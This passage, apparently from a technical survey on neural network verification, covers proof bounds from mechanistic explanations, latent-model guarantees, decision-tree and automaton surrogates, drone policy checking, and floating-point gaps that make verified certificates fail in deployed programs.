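| Check pairs, using the averaging trick below | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, without the trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Check pairs, with a crude bound on the third component | 2 million | practically 0% |

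Moving to triples reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and loses less than five percentage points. Going from triples to pairs reduces the computation by only another factor of 16, with a further loss of 25 points.

The bounds fall because a proof must use the worst case for everything the account leaves out. Suppose the margin by which a model gets the right answer is $f(y) + g(y,z)$, with $f(y) = y$ and $g(y,z) = -y + 0.1z$, where $y$ is between 0 and 10 and $z$ is either $-1$ or 1. The two $y$ terms cancel, so the smallest possible margin is $-0.1$. A proof that saves computation by minimising $f$ and $g$ separately uses $y = 0$ in $f$ and $y = 10$ in $g$, which gives a lower bound of $-10.1$.

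One can do much better if one knows that $g$ depends mostly on $y$. The average of $g$ over $z$ is $-y$. Moving this average into the first part gives $y - y = 0$ there and leaves $0.1z$ in the second, so the separate minima now add up to the correct $-0.1$. This averaging accounts for the difference between 34.9 and 70.2 per cent in the table.

Often there is no such structure to use. The attention scores are a product of several matrices, and this product is very close to a simple pattern in which only the size of the attended number matters. But if one simplifies each matrix separately and assumes that the errors combine in the worst possible way, the error bound for the product is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound becomes useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If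 so, this would be a serious obstacle for deeper networks, where errors can combine across more layers.

An incorrect account can't make the proof wrong, because the theorem behind each strategy holds for any weights and the calculation uses the model's real ones. If the account fits badly, the calculation gives a weaker bound. Gross and colleagues found that, among their models, those closer to the simple attention pattern tended to get better bounds from proofs of the same length.

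The bound can therefore be used to test an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this test for any account of a network's internal mechanism, since a good account should give a proof that is both short and tight. It also cites work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

The results so far are of limited use for trust constraints. The bound applies to average accuracy when every sequence is equally likely. A bound of 95.3 per cent still allows errors on nearly 800,000 sequences, so it could not prove that the model never makes a certain mistake. The models also lack the feed-forward layers and normalisation of ordinary transformers.

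### Learning a model of an unknown environment

To check for collisions and other events that depend on the environment, a verifier also needs the environment's dynamics. If the dynamics are known, it can compute a range for the actions, then a range for the next situation, and so on. Marzari and colleagues point out that the overestimate in these ranges grows with the number of steps. If the dynamics are unknown, a model of them must first be learned.

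Delgrange and colleagues start from a trained policy and an environment that they can run but not describe. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, a state consists of numbers such as the cart's position and the pole's angle, so there are infinitely many states. Their method trains several connected parts on recorded runs of the policy:

- a *state embedding* $\phi$, which assigns each real state $s$ one of a finite number of codes, called latent states;
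- an *action embedding* $\psi$, which turns a latent action $\bar a$, chosen in state $s$, into a real action;
- a Markov decision process $\bar P$ over the codes, which gives the probability of each next code;
- a *distilled policy*, which imitates the original but sees only the codes.

The distilled policy can run in both the real environment and the latent model. In the real environment, $\phi$ encodes the current state, the policy picks a latent action and $\psi$ translates it. In the latent model, the policy works with the codes directly. A model checker such as Storm can analyse the latent model because it is finite. The versions in the experiments had between 512 and 65,536 codes.

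The method reserves part of each code for the state's labels. For example, if a constraint uses the label "the pole has fallen", the code records whether it has, so the label always has the same value for the real state and its code.

Training can fail by giving nearly every state the same code. In one run on the cart problem, only two codes remained in use. Delgrange and colleagues prevented this partly by drawing training examples with rare codes more often.

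### The transition loss and the bound

The quality of the latent model depends on how well it predicts the next code. Let $\phi P(\cdot \mid s, \bar a)$ be the true distribution of the next code after latent action $\bar a$ in state $s$. The *transition loss* is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{s,\bar a}\; d_{TV}\big(\phi P(\cdot \mid s,\bar a),\; \bar P(\cdot \mid \phi(s),\bar a)\big),$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of codes. If the next code is really A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the model predicts 0.8 and 0.2, the difference is 0.1. The average is over the states and actions that occur when the distilled policy runs in the real environment.

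The bound concerns *discounted* reachability, in which reaching a target after $t$ steps counts as $\gamma^t$ instead of 1, for some $\gamma$ below 1. This is the same as the probability of reaching the target if, before each step, the run ends with probability $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a run lasts for 99 steps on average. Let $Q(s,\bar a)$ be the discounted probability of reaching the target in the real environment after taking $\bar a$ in $s$ and then following the distilled policy, and let $\bar Q$ be the same quantity in the latent model. Delgrange and colleagues prove that

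$$\mathbb{E}_{s,\bar a}\,\big|\,Q(s,\bar a) - \bar Q(\phi(s),\bar a)\,\big| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}.$$

The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is the average number of steps in a run, so the bound adds up the prediction error over those steps, much like the bound for approximate bisimulation without a deadline.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a loss of 0.001 gives a bound of about 0.1. If the latent model puts the discounted probability of a collision at 0.05, the true value could be as high as about 0.15, assuming the average error is typical. A loss of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.99, which is almost useless because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

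### Measuring the loss

The loss has to be estimated from runs, but comparing the two distributions directly in a given state would require returning to exactly that state many times to see what happens next. Delgrange and colleagues instead use a quantity that needs only one next state and is never below $L$ on average. At each step, they record the total probability that the model gave to the codes that did *not* come up, and they average these probabilities.

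The number of steps $T$ needed to estimate this average to within $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$, is

$$T \ge \frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

By this formula, estimating the loss to within 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence takes about 22,000 steps. The bound multiplies any error in the loss by 99, so estimating the bound to within 0.01 takes $99^2$ times as many steps, or about 215 million. A physical robot running at ten steps a second would need eight months. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which in its usual form assumes independent samples, so more steps may be needed when they are successive steps of a run.

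The estimate can also be far above the real loss. Suppose the next code is one of two, each with probability 0.5, and the model predicts these probabilities correctly. The real loss is 0, but the estimate is 0.5 because the model assigns probability 0.5 to the code that doesn't occur. Latent models contain a lot of this randomness even when the environment has none, because many different states share a code and may lead to different next codes.

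### What the experiments found

Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on five standard control problems, including the pole on a cart and a simulated lunar lander, and trained five models for each. The distilled policies eventually earned about as much reward as the originals. For most of the models, the final estimated transition loss was between 0.2 and 0.6.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, these losses give bounds between about 20 and 59 on a difference that cannot exceed 1. Delgrange and colleagues describe the losses themselves as upper bounds on the difference, but by their own formula this is true only if $\gamma$ is at most 0.5, when a run lasts one step on average. The bound falls below 1 only if runs average fewer than about five steps for a loss of 0.2 ($\gamma$ below about 0.83), or fewer than two steps for a loss of 0.6, and a lunar landing takes far longer.

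The latent models may still be accurate, since the estimates overstate the loss. But for realistic run lengths, the experiments don't prove it.

The same three researchers followed this with *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023). Their first method trained the latent model with a substitute for the transition loss, so successful training alone did not guarantee a small transition loss. The later method minimises a distance between the original policy's behaviour in the environment and the distilled policy's behaviour in the latent model, and this distance is more closely tied to the guarantees. It distils policies up to ten times faster, and the paper uses the resulting models to check time-to-failure properties, which concern how long the system runs before it fails.

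The bounds didn't become useful, however. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the reported transition losses of 0.13 to 0.65 give bounds of about 13 to 64. Even the lowest loss would have to fall by a factor of more than 100 to bring the bound down to 0.1.

### Which states and which policy the bound covers

Even a small bound would allow large errors in rare states, and dangerous situations are often rare. The bound limits only the average error over the states that the distilled policy visits, so a state that comes up once in 10,000 steps could have the largest possible error, 1, and add only 0.0001 to the average.

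A typical trust constraint limits the probability of a collision from the start of a run, so the error in the starting state matters too. If each run lasts 200 steps, the system spends only one step in 200 in that state, so the error there could be 200 times the average. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 at the start with $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss would have to be below about one in two million.

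Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes current error estimates as conservative and often static, meaning that they assume fixed data or a fully explored environment. For example, a delivery robot has mostly driven along a warehouse's main corridor and then finds a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because its data contain no forklifts there. Delgrange proposes updating the error estimates as new data arrive and treating such routes as uncertified until then. The paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test this proposal.

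The bound also assumes that the environment is *ergodic*, which roughly means that a run keeps returning to the same set of states, and that the share of time it spends in each of them in the long run does not depend on where it started. Training environments usually meet this condition because they restart after every episode, but a physical robot that breaks beyond repair does not restart. Without the assumption, the guarantee covers only the states in which the system eventually stays for good. If every run of the robot eventually ends in a breakdown, the guarantee covers only the state "broken" and not the period before it.

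All these results concern the distilled policy. Delgrange and colleagues compared it with the original by average reward over 30 episodes, but two policies can earn the same average reward while taking different risks. For example, a lander that descends slowly and safely could earn the same average reward as one that saves fuel but crashes once in a thousand landings.

An engineer can avoid this problem by deploying the distilled policy together with its two embeddings. The bound then applies to the policy that runs, and the original is used only to train it. If the original policy stays in use, the proof about the distilled one doesn't carry over without separate evidence that the two behave alike.

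## Trees, automata and programs that imitate a network

The methods of the previous section produce a simpler model and a proof of how it relates to the original. It is often easier to fit a simpler model to the network's behaviour and verify that model instead. This model, called a *surrogate*, comes without a proof that it includes all the original's behaviour. Its *fidelity* is how closely it matches the original, usually measured as the share of test inputs on which the two give the same output. Decision trees can imitate policies, finite automata can imitate networks that read sequences, and short programs can imitate networks that have learned an algorithm.

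### Fitting a decision tree to a policy

A decision tree is a series of comparisons, such as "is the car ahead within 20 metres?", in which each path ends in a leaf that specifies an action.

The obvious way to get a tree from a network is to record the network's decisions and fit a tree to them. But the tree will make some mistakes, and these can lead to situations that the network never got into, so the records contain nothing about them. VIPER, an algorithm from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deals with this by letting the tree drive during training:

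1. Run the network and record each state with the action the network chose.
2. Draw a sample from the records, favouring states where a mistake would be costly, and fit a tree to it.
3. Run the tree. For every state it reaches, add a record of what the network would have done there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the tree that performs best.

Steps 1 and 3 come from an older algorithm, DAGGER. VIPER adds the weighting in step 2. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total future reward if the system takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the network takes over afterwards, and let $V(s)$ be the total if the network also chooses the first action. The weight of a state is

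$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

the loss from the worst possible mistake there. On an open road, braking for no reason might reduce a car's future reward from 100 to 99, which gives a weight of 1. Just behind a stopped truck, failing to brake might reduce it from 90 to 0, which gives a weight of 90. The sample then favours the second state by 90 to 1.

Bastani and colleagues show why this matters with a corridor in which the best policy walks left and turns off just before the end to collect a prize. A policy that always walks left agrees with the best one in every state except the turning, but earns nothing. One that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but finds another prize worth nearly as much. Ranking these two policies by fidelity would put the one that earns nothing first. However, VIPER's weights come from the reward, so if the reward doesn't penalise something that the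 trust constraint forbids, the weights won't make VIPER imitate the network more closely where it matters for the constraint.

For the video game Pong, VIPER found a tree with 769 nodes that won every point, as the original network did. DAGGER without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes. Bastani and colleagues then computed how far the game's state could change before the tree changed its action. This took under 3 seconds for each of five states. For a network trained on the same game, a verifier available at the time took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out on the fifth after an hour.

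They also extracted a tree for cart-pole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. A three-node tree earned the full reward, and the logic solver Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that, under a linear approximation of the physics, the pole stays up for the first ten steps.

The cart-pole task lasts 200 steps, so a ten-step check covers only a small part of it. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) extracted new cart-pole trees with VIPER and checked them for all 200 steps. Their verifier starts with a box that contains every starting state. It splits the box along the tree's comparisons so that each piece has a single action, computes a new box around the states each piece can reach in the next step, and repeats. They selected three trees with near-perfect average reward. All three passed for ten steps, but none passed for 200, and for two of them they found actual runs in which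 the controller fails. One of these two trees failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states, so a test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of revealing the fault.

*MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to extract trees for several agents that act together. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that VIPER's trees perform poorly when no tree approximates the network well.

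Ringer and Tokio (2026) observe in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* that extracted trees are often too large for people to understand reliably. They simplify a tree one edit at a time and keep an edit only if a statistical test shows that the tree's reward has not become appreciably worse. A tree simplified this way needs to be verified again, because König and colleagues found unsafe trees with near-perfect reward.

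### Learning an automaton by queries

A finite automaton reads a sequence one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the sequence depending on the state it ends in. A recurrent network also updates a state after each symbol, but that state is a vector of real numbers, so the network's possible states can't be read off as a short list.

The L* algorithm, published by Dana Angluin in 1987, learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the network accepts a particular sequence. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every sequence and, if not, returns a sequence on which they differ.

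Suppose a network accepts strings that contain an even number of 1s. It accepts the empty string and rejects "1", so the automaton needs at least two states. It also accepts "0" and "11", so both seem to lead back to the first state, and it rejects "10", which seems to stay in the second. L* then proposes a two-state automaton and makes an equivalence query.

Running the network answers a membership query, but equivalence queries are difficult because there are infinitely many sequences. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, answer them approximately by comparing L*'s automaton with a second one. They build the second automaton by dividing the network's state vectors into regions and treating each region as one state. When they find a sequence on which the two automata disagree, they run the network on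 it. If L*'s automaton is wrong, L* learns from the sequence. If the second automaton is wrong, they split one of its regions. The process stops when the two automata agree, but Weiss and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee that L*'s automaton matches the network.

In 54 experiments on networks trained with small random languages, the method recovered exactly the intended language 36 times. It also exposed faults in networks that had passed every test. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples correctly. In a little over two seconds, the method found that this network also accepted "5x.nem", which has no @ sign. The method never found a usable automaton for this network. After about three minutes, L* proposed one with 134 states, but its accuracy on the training examples was close to chance.

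Another network had learned to recognise balanced brackets. The extracted automaton agreed with it on 99.98 per cent of the training strings but could only handle brackets nested up to eight deep. No finite automaton can count nesting of unlimited depth, so a language like this needs a grammar.

Later methods cover more kinds of network. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) learns from recorded runs and allows infinitely many input symbols, which sensor readings require. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, have no state that they update symbol by symbol, so *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) approximates a transformer by a machine with continuous states, then applies L* to it.

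da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, need only the network's accept-or-reject decisions, so their method works on transformers directly. They answer equivalence queries by random sampling. From a transformer trained on balanced brackets, they extracted a grammar with two rules, which is exactly the correct grammar for balanced brackets.

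The transformer itself is far from correct. An earlier version of the method recorded "reject" for unbalanced strings without running the network on them. When da Silva and Yovine ran the network on such strings, it accepted 9,535 of the 12,001 they tried. This is not an estimate of the network's overall error rate, because the algorithm chose the strings as it went along. Suppose the trust constraint is that the network never accepts an unbalanced string. A verifier could prove that the two-rule grammar satisfies this constraint even though the network violates it. The random sampling would not reveal the problem, because it compares the grammar with the recorded answers and not with the network.

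*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives the first formal reduction from decoder-only transformers, the kind that generate text, to weighted automata, which attach numbers to their transitions and can represent probabilities. The paper also identifies a computational barrier at realistic vocabulary sizes, which it gives as the reason automata-based verification of practical language models has remained infeasible.

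### Turning a network's mechanism into code

Trees and automata reproduce what a network does from its answers to chosen inputs. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, look inside the network and turn its mechanism into a Python program. Their system, MIPS, has four steps, which are easiest to follow for a recurrent network that adds two binary numbers:

1. *Train.* MIPS searches for the smallest network that makes no mistakes on the test data.
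2. *Simplify.* It rewrites the weights in a simpler form that computes the same thing, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. *Extract a finite-state machine.* The adder's state vectors form four tight clusters, which MIPS interprets as the four combinations of two bits.
4. *Find formulas.* MIPS tries all 24 ways of labelling the four clusters and keeps the one with the shortest program. One bit turns out to be the output digit, and the other is the carry.

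The resulting program adds binary numbers with the carrying method children learn at school. Of the two input bits and the carry, if an odd number are 1, the new digit is 1, and if at least two are 1, the new carry is 1.

In other tasks the states represent whole numbers. If a state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS rewrites the values as $1.5k + 0.2$ with $k = 1, 2, 4, 5$ and looks for a formula in terms of $k$.

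MIPS found a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks that a network had already learned perfectly. Some attempts failed only because noise put a few wrong entries in the transition table. Others failed because the network calculated with continuous quantities, for example to find the most frequent digit, and so had no finite set of states to extract.

Michaud and colleagues used the verification tool Dafny, with some manual work, to prove that the extracted adder is correct for any binary numbers. The proof covers only the program. On inputs much longer than the training examples, the network's state could drift away from the four clusters, which the program does not model.

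MIPS worked only on recurrent networks, and its developers left transformers for later. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for extracting programs from small transformers, which the researchers trained in the ordinary way. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The method can translate a transformer exactly into a RASP program if the transformer's normalisation steps are effectively linear. For one four-layer transformer, trained to find the most frequent character in a string, the exact program had more than 16 million lines. Huang and colleagues then removed everything that made little difference to the output, which left three lines that count the characters and pick the most frequent.

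A proof about the 16-million-line program would carry over to the transformer, as far as the normalisation assumption holds, but the program is far too long to be easier to verify than the network. The short program is easy to analyse, but the only evidence that it matches the transformer is that the two agree on samples. Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful even if the program differs from the network on up to 10 per cent of inputs. A short program might still help in finding a compact proof of the kind described in the previous section.

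The method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and on 9 of 14 formal languages. In all these cases, the transformers also handled longer inputs than they had seen in training. The method failed whenever a transformer did not generalise to longer inputs. Huang and colleagues argue that such transformers probably contain no short program to extract. This limits the method's use for verification, because networks that generalise badly are the ones that most need checking.

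### Verifying drone policies through decision trees

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) use decision trees to check trust constraints on a team of simulated drones. Three to seven drones have 200 steps to capture three stationary targets on a 20-by-20 grid. Each drone has a neural policy and can send one of 128 messages to drones within eight cells.

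For each drone, Farooq and Iqbal fitted a tree to 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes. Unlike VIPER, their procedure counts every disagreement between tree and network equally. Trees that used the drones' 14 raw observations, such as position and velocity, matched the networks on only 78.2 per cent of decisions, so Farooq and Iqbal designed 50 features. Adding spatial features, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised agreement to 89.4 per cent, features of the messages raised it to 94.7 per cent, and features of the task, such as the time remaining, raised it to 97.9 per cent. Each tree has about 1,800 internal nodes.

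Fidelity also depended on the design of the networks. It was only 86.3 and 84.7 per cent for two other designs, in which drones exchange continuous signals, although these drones completed the task about as often. Choosing a suitable network before training can make it easier to extract a tree.

A translator then turns the trees into a Markov chain for the model checker PRISM, rewriting every comparison to use whole numbers. For example, since drones occupy grid cells, "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12".

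The chain includes an allowance for the tree's mistakes. At each leaf, the tree's action has a probability equal to the share of held-out examples there that have this action, 0.94 on average. The remaining probability is split equally among the other four actions. Farooq and Iqbal say they do not claim this is formally conservative, and it can understate the probability of a dangerous action. Suppose the tree's action at some leaf is to stay put, and the network does the same 94 per cent of the time but otherwise always moves right, into another drone. The chain gives the move to the right a probability of only 1.5 per cent instead of 6.

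A joint model of five drones would be too large, so Farooq and Iqbal check for collisions one pair at a time. They model the other drones as a random process and estimate its probabilities from another 1,000 runs. The probability of any collision is at most the sum of the pairwise collision probabilities, provided those are correct.

For five drones, the check took 52 minutes, and 16 of the 18 properties held, including all five safety properties. The collision probability was 0.3 per cent, below the limit of 1 per cent. The other two properties failed because the drones captured all three targets with probability 43.8 per cent instead of the required 50 and did not specialise in different roles often enough.

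Farooq and Iqbal then simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes. They report the comparison for six properties:

| Property | Tree model | Original networks |
|---|---|---|
| Drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep a minimum separation | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Drones capture at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Drones capture all targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |
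| Drones coordinate a capture | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The three safety results differ by at most 0.6 percentage points, and the others by up to 4.4.

### Does the result carry over to the networks?

Farooq and Iqbal conclude that the verified safety properties transfer to the original networks. A fidelity of 97.9 per cent can't establish this, because disagreements accumulate. A drone's tree and its network disagree on 2.1 per cent of decisions. If the disagreements are independent, a drone gets through a 200-step run without any with probability

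$$0.979^{200} \approx 0.014,$$

or about 1.4 per cent. On average, a full-length run contains about four disagreements per drone, or 21 for a team of five.

The paper's worst-case bound adds the disagreement rate to the verified probability once for each step, which gives $0.003 + 200 \times 0.021 \approx 4.2$. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, as Farooq and Iqbal say. For the bound to keep even a single drone under the 1 per cent limit, the disagreement rate would have to be below 0.0035 per cent. Their 20,000 test decisions could not have established a rate that low, even with no disagreements.

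The disagreements are not independent. Farooq and Iqbal found that 68 per cent of them occur where a drone has at least three others in range, and only 7 per cent occur within two cells of another drone, where a collision is most likely. They say this explains why the safety results match so closely. But with 21 disagreements per full-length run, 7 per cent is about 1.5 per run that occur within two cells of another drone. Most of these must be harmless, since collisions are rare, but the fidelity figure doesn't show that.

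The evidence for the networks' safety therefore comes from the simulation. A collision rate of 0.2 per cent means about 20 collisions in 10,000 runs, so with 95 per cent confidence the true rate is between about 0.12 and 0.31 per cent for random starting positions on this grid. This is good evidence that the networks meet the 1 per cent limit, and it doesn't depend on the extracted tree or the PRISM analysis.

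The simulation also provides weaker support for the tree model than the paper suggests. It leaves out two of the five safety properties. The paper describes the safety differences as within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but each is larger than the margin in the paper's table. For minimum separation, the difference is 0.6 points and the margin is 0.29. The differences are therefore probably errors in the tree model rather than sampling noise. In all six comparisons the networks did better than the model predicted, which is reassuring, but no proof guarantees that the model always underestimates them.

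One worst-case calculation in the paper is wrong. For seven drones, adding up the 21 pairs gives a collision probability of 0.41 per cent. Farooq and Iqbal allow for an error of up to 0.08 percentage points in each pair, or 1.68 points in total, and state that the result stays well below 1 per cent. Adding the error gives 2.09 per cent, more than twice that limit. Even for five drones, with 10 pairs, the same allowance brings the total to 1.1 per cent.

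The allowance may be too large, because 0.08 points appears to be how much the whole team's collision probability changed when Farooq and Iqbal halved the data for the neighbour model. If so, however, it measures only how sensitive the estimate is to that one change, and the error could be larger. They propose replacing the estimated probabilities with ranges, which they expect to raise the verified collision probability to about 0.8 per cent.

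### Deploying the surrogate

A surrogate can serve as evidence about a network, as in the drone study, or it can replace the network. Bastani and colleagues' work on a simplified Pong, in which a paddle must keep a ball in play, illustrates the difference.

Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. Z3 then found a counterexample: if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The original network does not make this mistake, although they acknowledge that they can't tell whether it makes others. The counterexample was therefore a false alarm about the network, and a proof about the tree would not have established anything about the network either.

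The counterexample was still a real fault in the tree as a controller, and it was easy to fix. Bastani and colleagues added one comparison at the top of the tree, which selects a safer action in the problem region, and Z3 proved that the new tree never loses. As with the distilled policies in the previous section, deploying the tree itself removes the gap between the surrogate and the network. The verifier can find any fault that the tree copies from the network. The proof still relies on the model of the environment and on the code that runs the tree.

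Replacing the network with a tree can reduce performance, though it did not in the full version of Pong, where both won every point. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree earned a reward of 4,014, about 4 per cent less than the network's 4,189. That tree had 9,757 nodes, and Bastani and colleagues did not verify it.

Going by the tree model's figures, a team of drones controlled by the trees would capture all the targets in about 44 per cent of runs instead of 48. The random actions at the leaves would no longer be necessary, because the drones would always follow their trees. But Farooq and Iqbal would have to re-estimate the neighbours' behaviour from runs in which every drone uses its tree.

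Training a tree to satisfy a constraint can reduce its performance more than training it to imitate a network. König and colleagues train trees directly on the task, without a network. When verification fails, they trace the violation back to earlier states and continue training from there. On cart-pole, this raised the average number of steps with a safety proof from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but lowered the average reward from 496 to 423 out of 500. They could not prove any tree safe for all 200 steps, usually because the verifier ran out of memory. They think the reward probably fell because the extra training stopped at step 200, whereas the reward counts 500 steps.

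In a second task, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Of 60 attempts, 53 produced a tree that provably gets the car to the goal within 200 steps from every starting position, and the average reward rose from 84 to 92.

Replacing the network is practical only when a small model can do the whole task. The tree for Pong receives positions and velocities that other code has extracted from the image, and the proofs do not cover that code. For balanced brackets, the two-rule grammar would be a better classifier than the transformer it came from, since it rejects every unbalanced string. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a simple program could express a whole large language model, though they suggest that such a model might contain small programs for particular tasks.

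## From the verified network to the program that runs

Most network verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers. The program that runs stores each number in a fixed number of bits, usually 32 or fewer, and rounds after almost every operation. This implementation gap remains even when the exported file faithfully copies the trained network and a sound verifier has proved the property.

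### One sum with two answers

Single precision, the standard 32-bit format, keeps 24 significant binary digits. It represents every whole number up to $2^{24}$ (16,777,216) exactly, but the next number it can represent is $2^{24}+2$. Suppose a program computes

$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}.$$

In single precision, a program that evaluates $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ from left to right first computes $2^{24}+1$. This lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the usual rule for ties rounds it down to $2^{24}$. Subtracting $2^{24}$ then gives 0. If the program subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets the correct answer, 1. Double precision, with 53 binary digits, gives 1 in both orders, but has the same problem at $2^{53}$.

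A neuron adds up its weighted inputs, often hundreds or thousands of them, and the mathematical definition of the network leaves the order open. Several things settle it in practice:

- the hardware, because a graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among parallel units and then combines the partial sums;
- the library, because each has its own routines, and some switch between convolution algorithms while the program runs;
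- the batch size, meaning the number of inputs processed together, which affects how the library divides the work;
- layer fusion, in which the framework merges two steps, such as convolution and batch normalisation, to save time.

PyTorch and Keras have settings that fix the choice of algorithm, but ONNX's own runtime does not, as Cordeiro and colleagues note.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

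*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "sound". A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its bounds always contain the output that the network would have in exact arithmetic. It is *practically sound* if they contain every output that the deployed program can produce, whatever order it does the arithmetic in. Many verifiers compute with rounded numbers themselves and round every range outwards to compensate, which makes them theoretically but not practically sound.

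The sum above shows the difference. A verifier that subtracts first gets the range $[0,0]$ and then $[1,1]$, which contains the exact answer but not the 0 that a left-to-right program returns. If the verifier also works from left to right, $2^{24}+1$ is not representable, so the verifier replaces it with the range from $2^{24}$ to $2^{24}+2$. After the subtraction it has $[0,2]$, which contains the results of both programs.

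Szász and colleagues prove three general results about verifiers that add up constants in this way:

- The verifier's range always contains the exact sum (Proposition 6.1). Its lower end is also safe for the program if the verifier uses an order that gives the program's smallest possible result, and its upper end is safe if the order gives the largest.
- If the program may use any order, then for some inputs and some choice of the verifier's order, the range misses a result that the program can produce (Proposition 6.2).
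- Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always give the smallest result, and neither does adding them from largest to smallest absolute value (Proposition 6.3).

The last result rules out two obvious shortcuts for finding a safe order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding one is NP-hard in general. Every network contains sums, so the problem also arises in networks. It also affects verifiers that track formulas instead of plain ranges, because on a sum of constants they reduce to range calculations.

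Proposition 6.1 also provides a solution for programs that always use the same order. That order gives both the program's smallest and its largest result, so a range-based verifier that copies the order, the number format and the rounding rule is practically sound.

Szász and colleagues also tested eight verifiers on image classifiers designed to behave differently depending on the precision or the order of operations. None was practically sound, including β-CROWN, one of the methods behind the competition winner α,β-CROWN. One classifier was right on 98.11 per cent of test images in double precision and on 0.11 per cent in single precision. Another classifier's accuracy changed between the same two figures on a GPU when the batch size changed from 1 to 10.

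The tests show that a successful proof doesn't limit how badly the deployed program can behave. They don't show how often rounding invalidates a proof in normal use, because ordinary training is very unlikely to produce networks like these. Szász and colleagues tried eight environments, and none triggered the bad behaviour in the network that was hardest for the verifiers. They argue that a verifier should cover that behaviour anyway, because nobody can list every order of operations that a complex system might use.

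### False certificates for ordinary networks

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured the effect on networks that nobody had tampered with. The property was robustness: no input within distance $\varepsilon$ of a given image $x$ receives a different class. A fast way to prove it uses a *Lipschitz constant* $L$, which limits how quickly the winning class's margin over a competitor can change. If the margin is $m(x)$, it can fall by at most $L\varepsilon$ within distance $\varepsilon$, so the image is robust when

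$$m(x) > L\varepsilon$$

for every competing class. With a margin of 2, $L = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, and the class can't change.

The constant is usually higher than the network's actual sensitivity, so the spare margin might absorb rounding errors. Murray tested this on a certifier by Tobler and colleagues. The certifier has been formally verified and calculates with exact fractions, so the only remaining gap was the network's own rounding. The networks classify handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

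The hope was wrong in principle. For each network, in single precision, Murray found 30 pairs of inputs that the program classified differently although the certifier had ruled this out. The inputs in each pair were about $4\times10^{-8}$ to $2\times10^{-6}$ apart. The standard distances for these networks, between 0.141 and 0.3, are at least tens of thousands of times larger. Murray also attacked certified test images at the standard distances and found no false certificates.

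Murray then chose some of the weights adversarially to make the rounding errors larger. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the other two lost less than two percentage points. At the standard distances, the search now found counterexamples to 0.25 per cent of the certificates for digits, 2.5 per cent of those for clothing and 7.9 per cent of those for photographs. These are minimum figures because the search can miss counterexamples. The altered networks are almost the same as the originals in exact arithmetic, so the certifier could not detect the problem.

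### A separate bound on rounding

Rounding can make the program's output jump by a fixed amount between two almost identical inputs. A larger Lipschitz constant would not cover this jump, because the bound it gives shrinks to zero with the distance between the inputs. Murray instead keeps the constant for the exact network and separately bounds how far the program's output can differ from that network's output.

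Let $\hat m$ be the margin that the program computes and $m$ the exact one. Let $E_0$ bound the rounding error in the margin at the image $x$, and $E_\varepsilon$ the error at any input within distance $\varepsilon$. For every such input $x'$,

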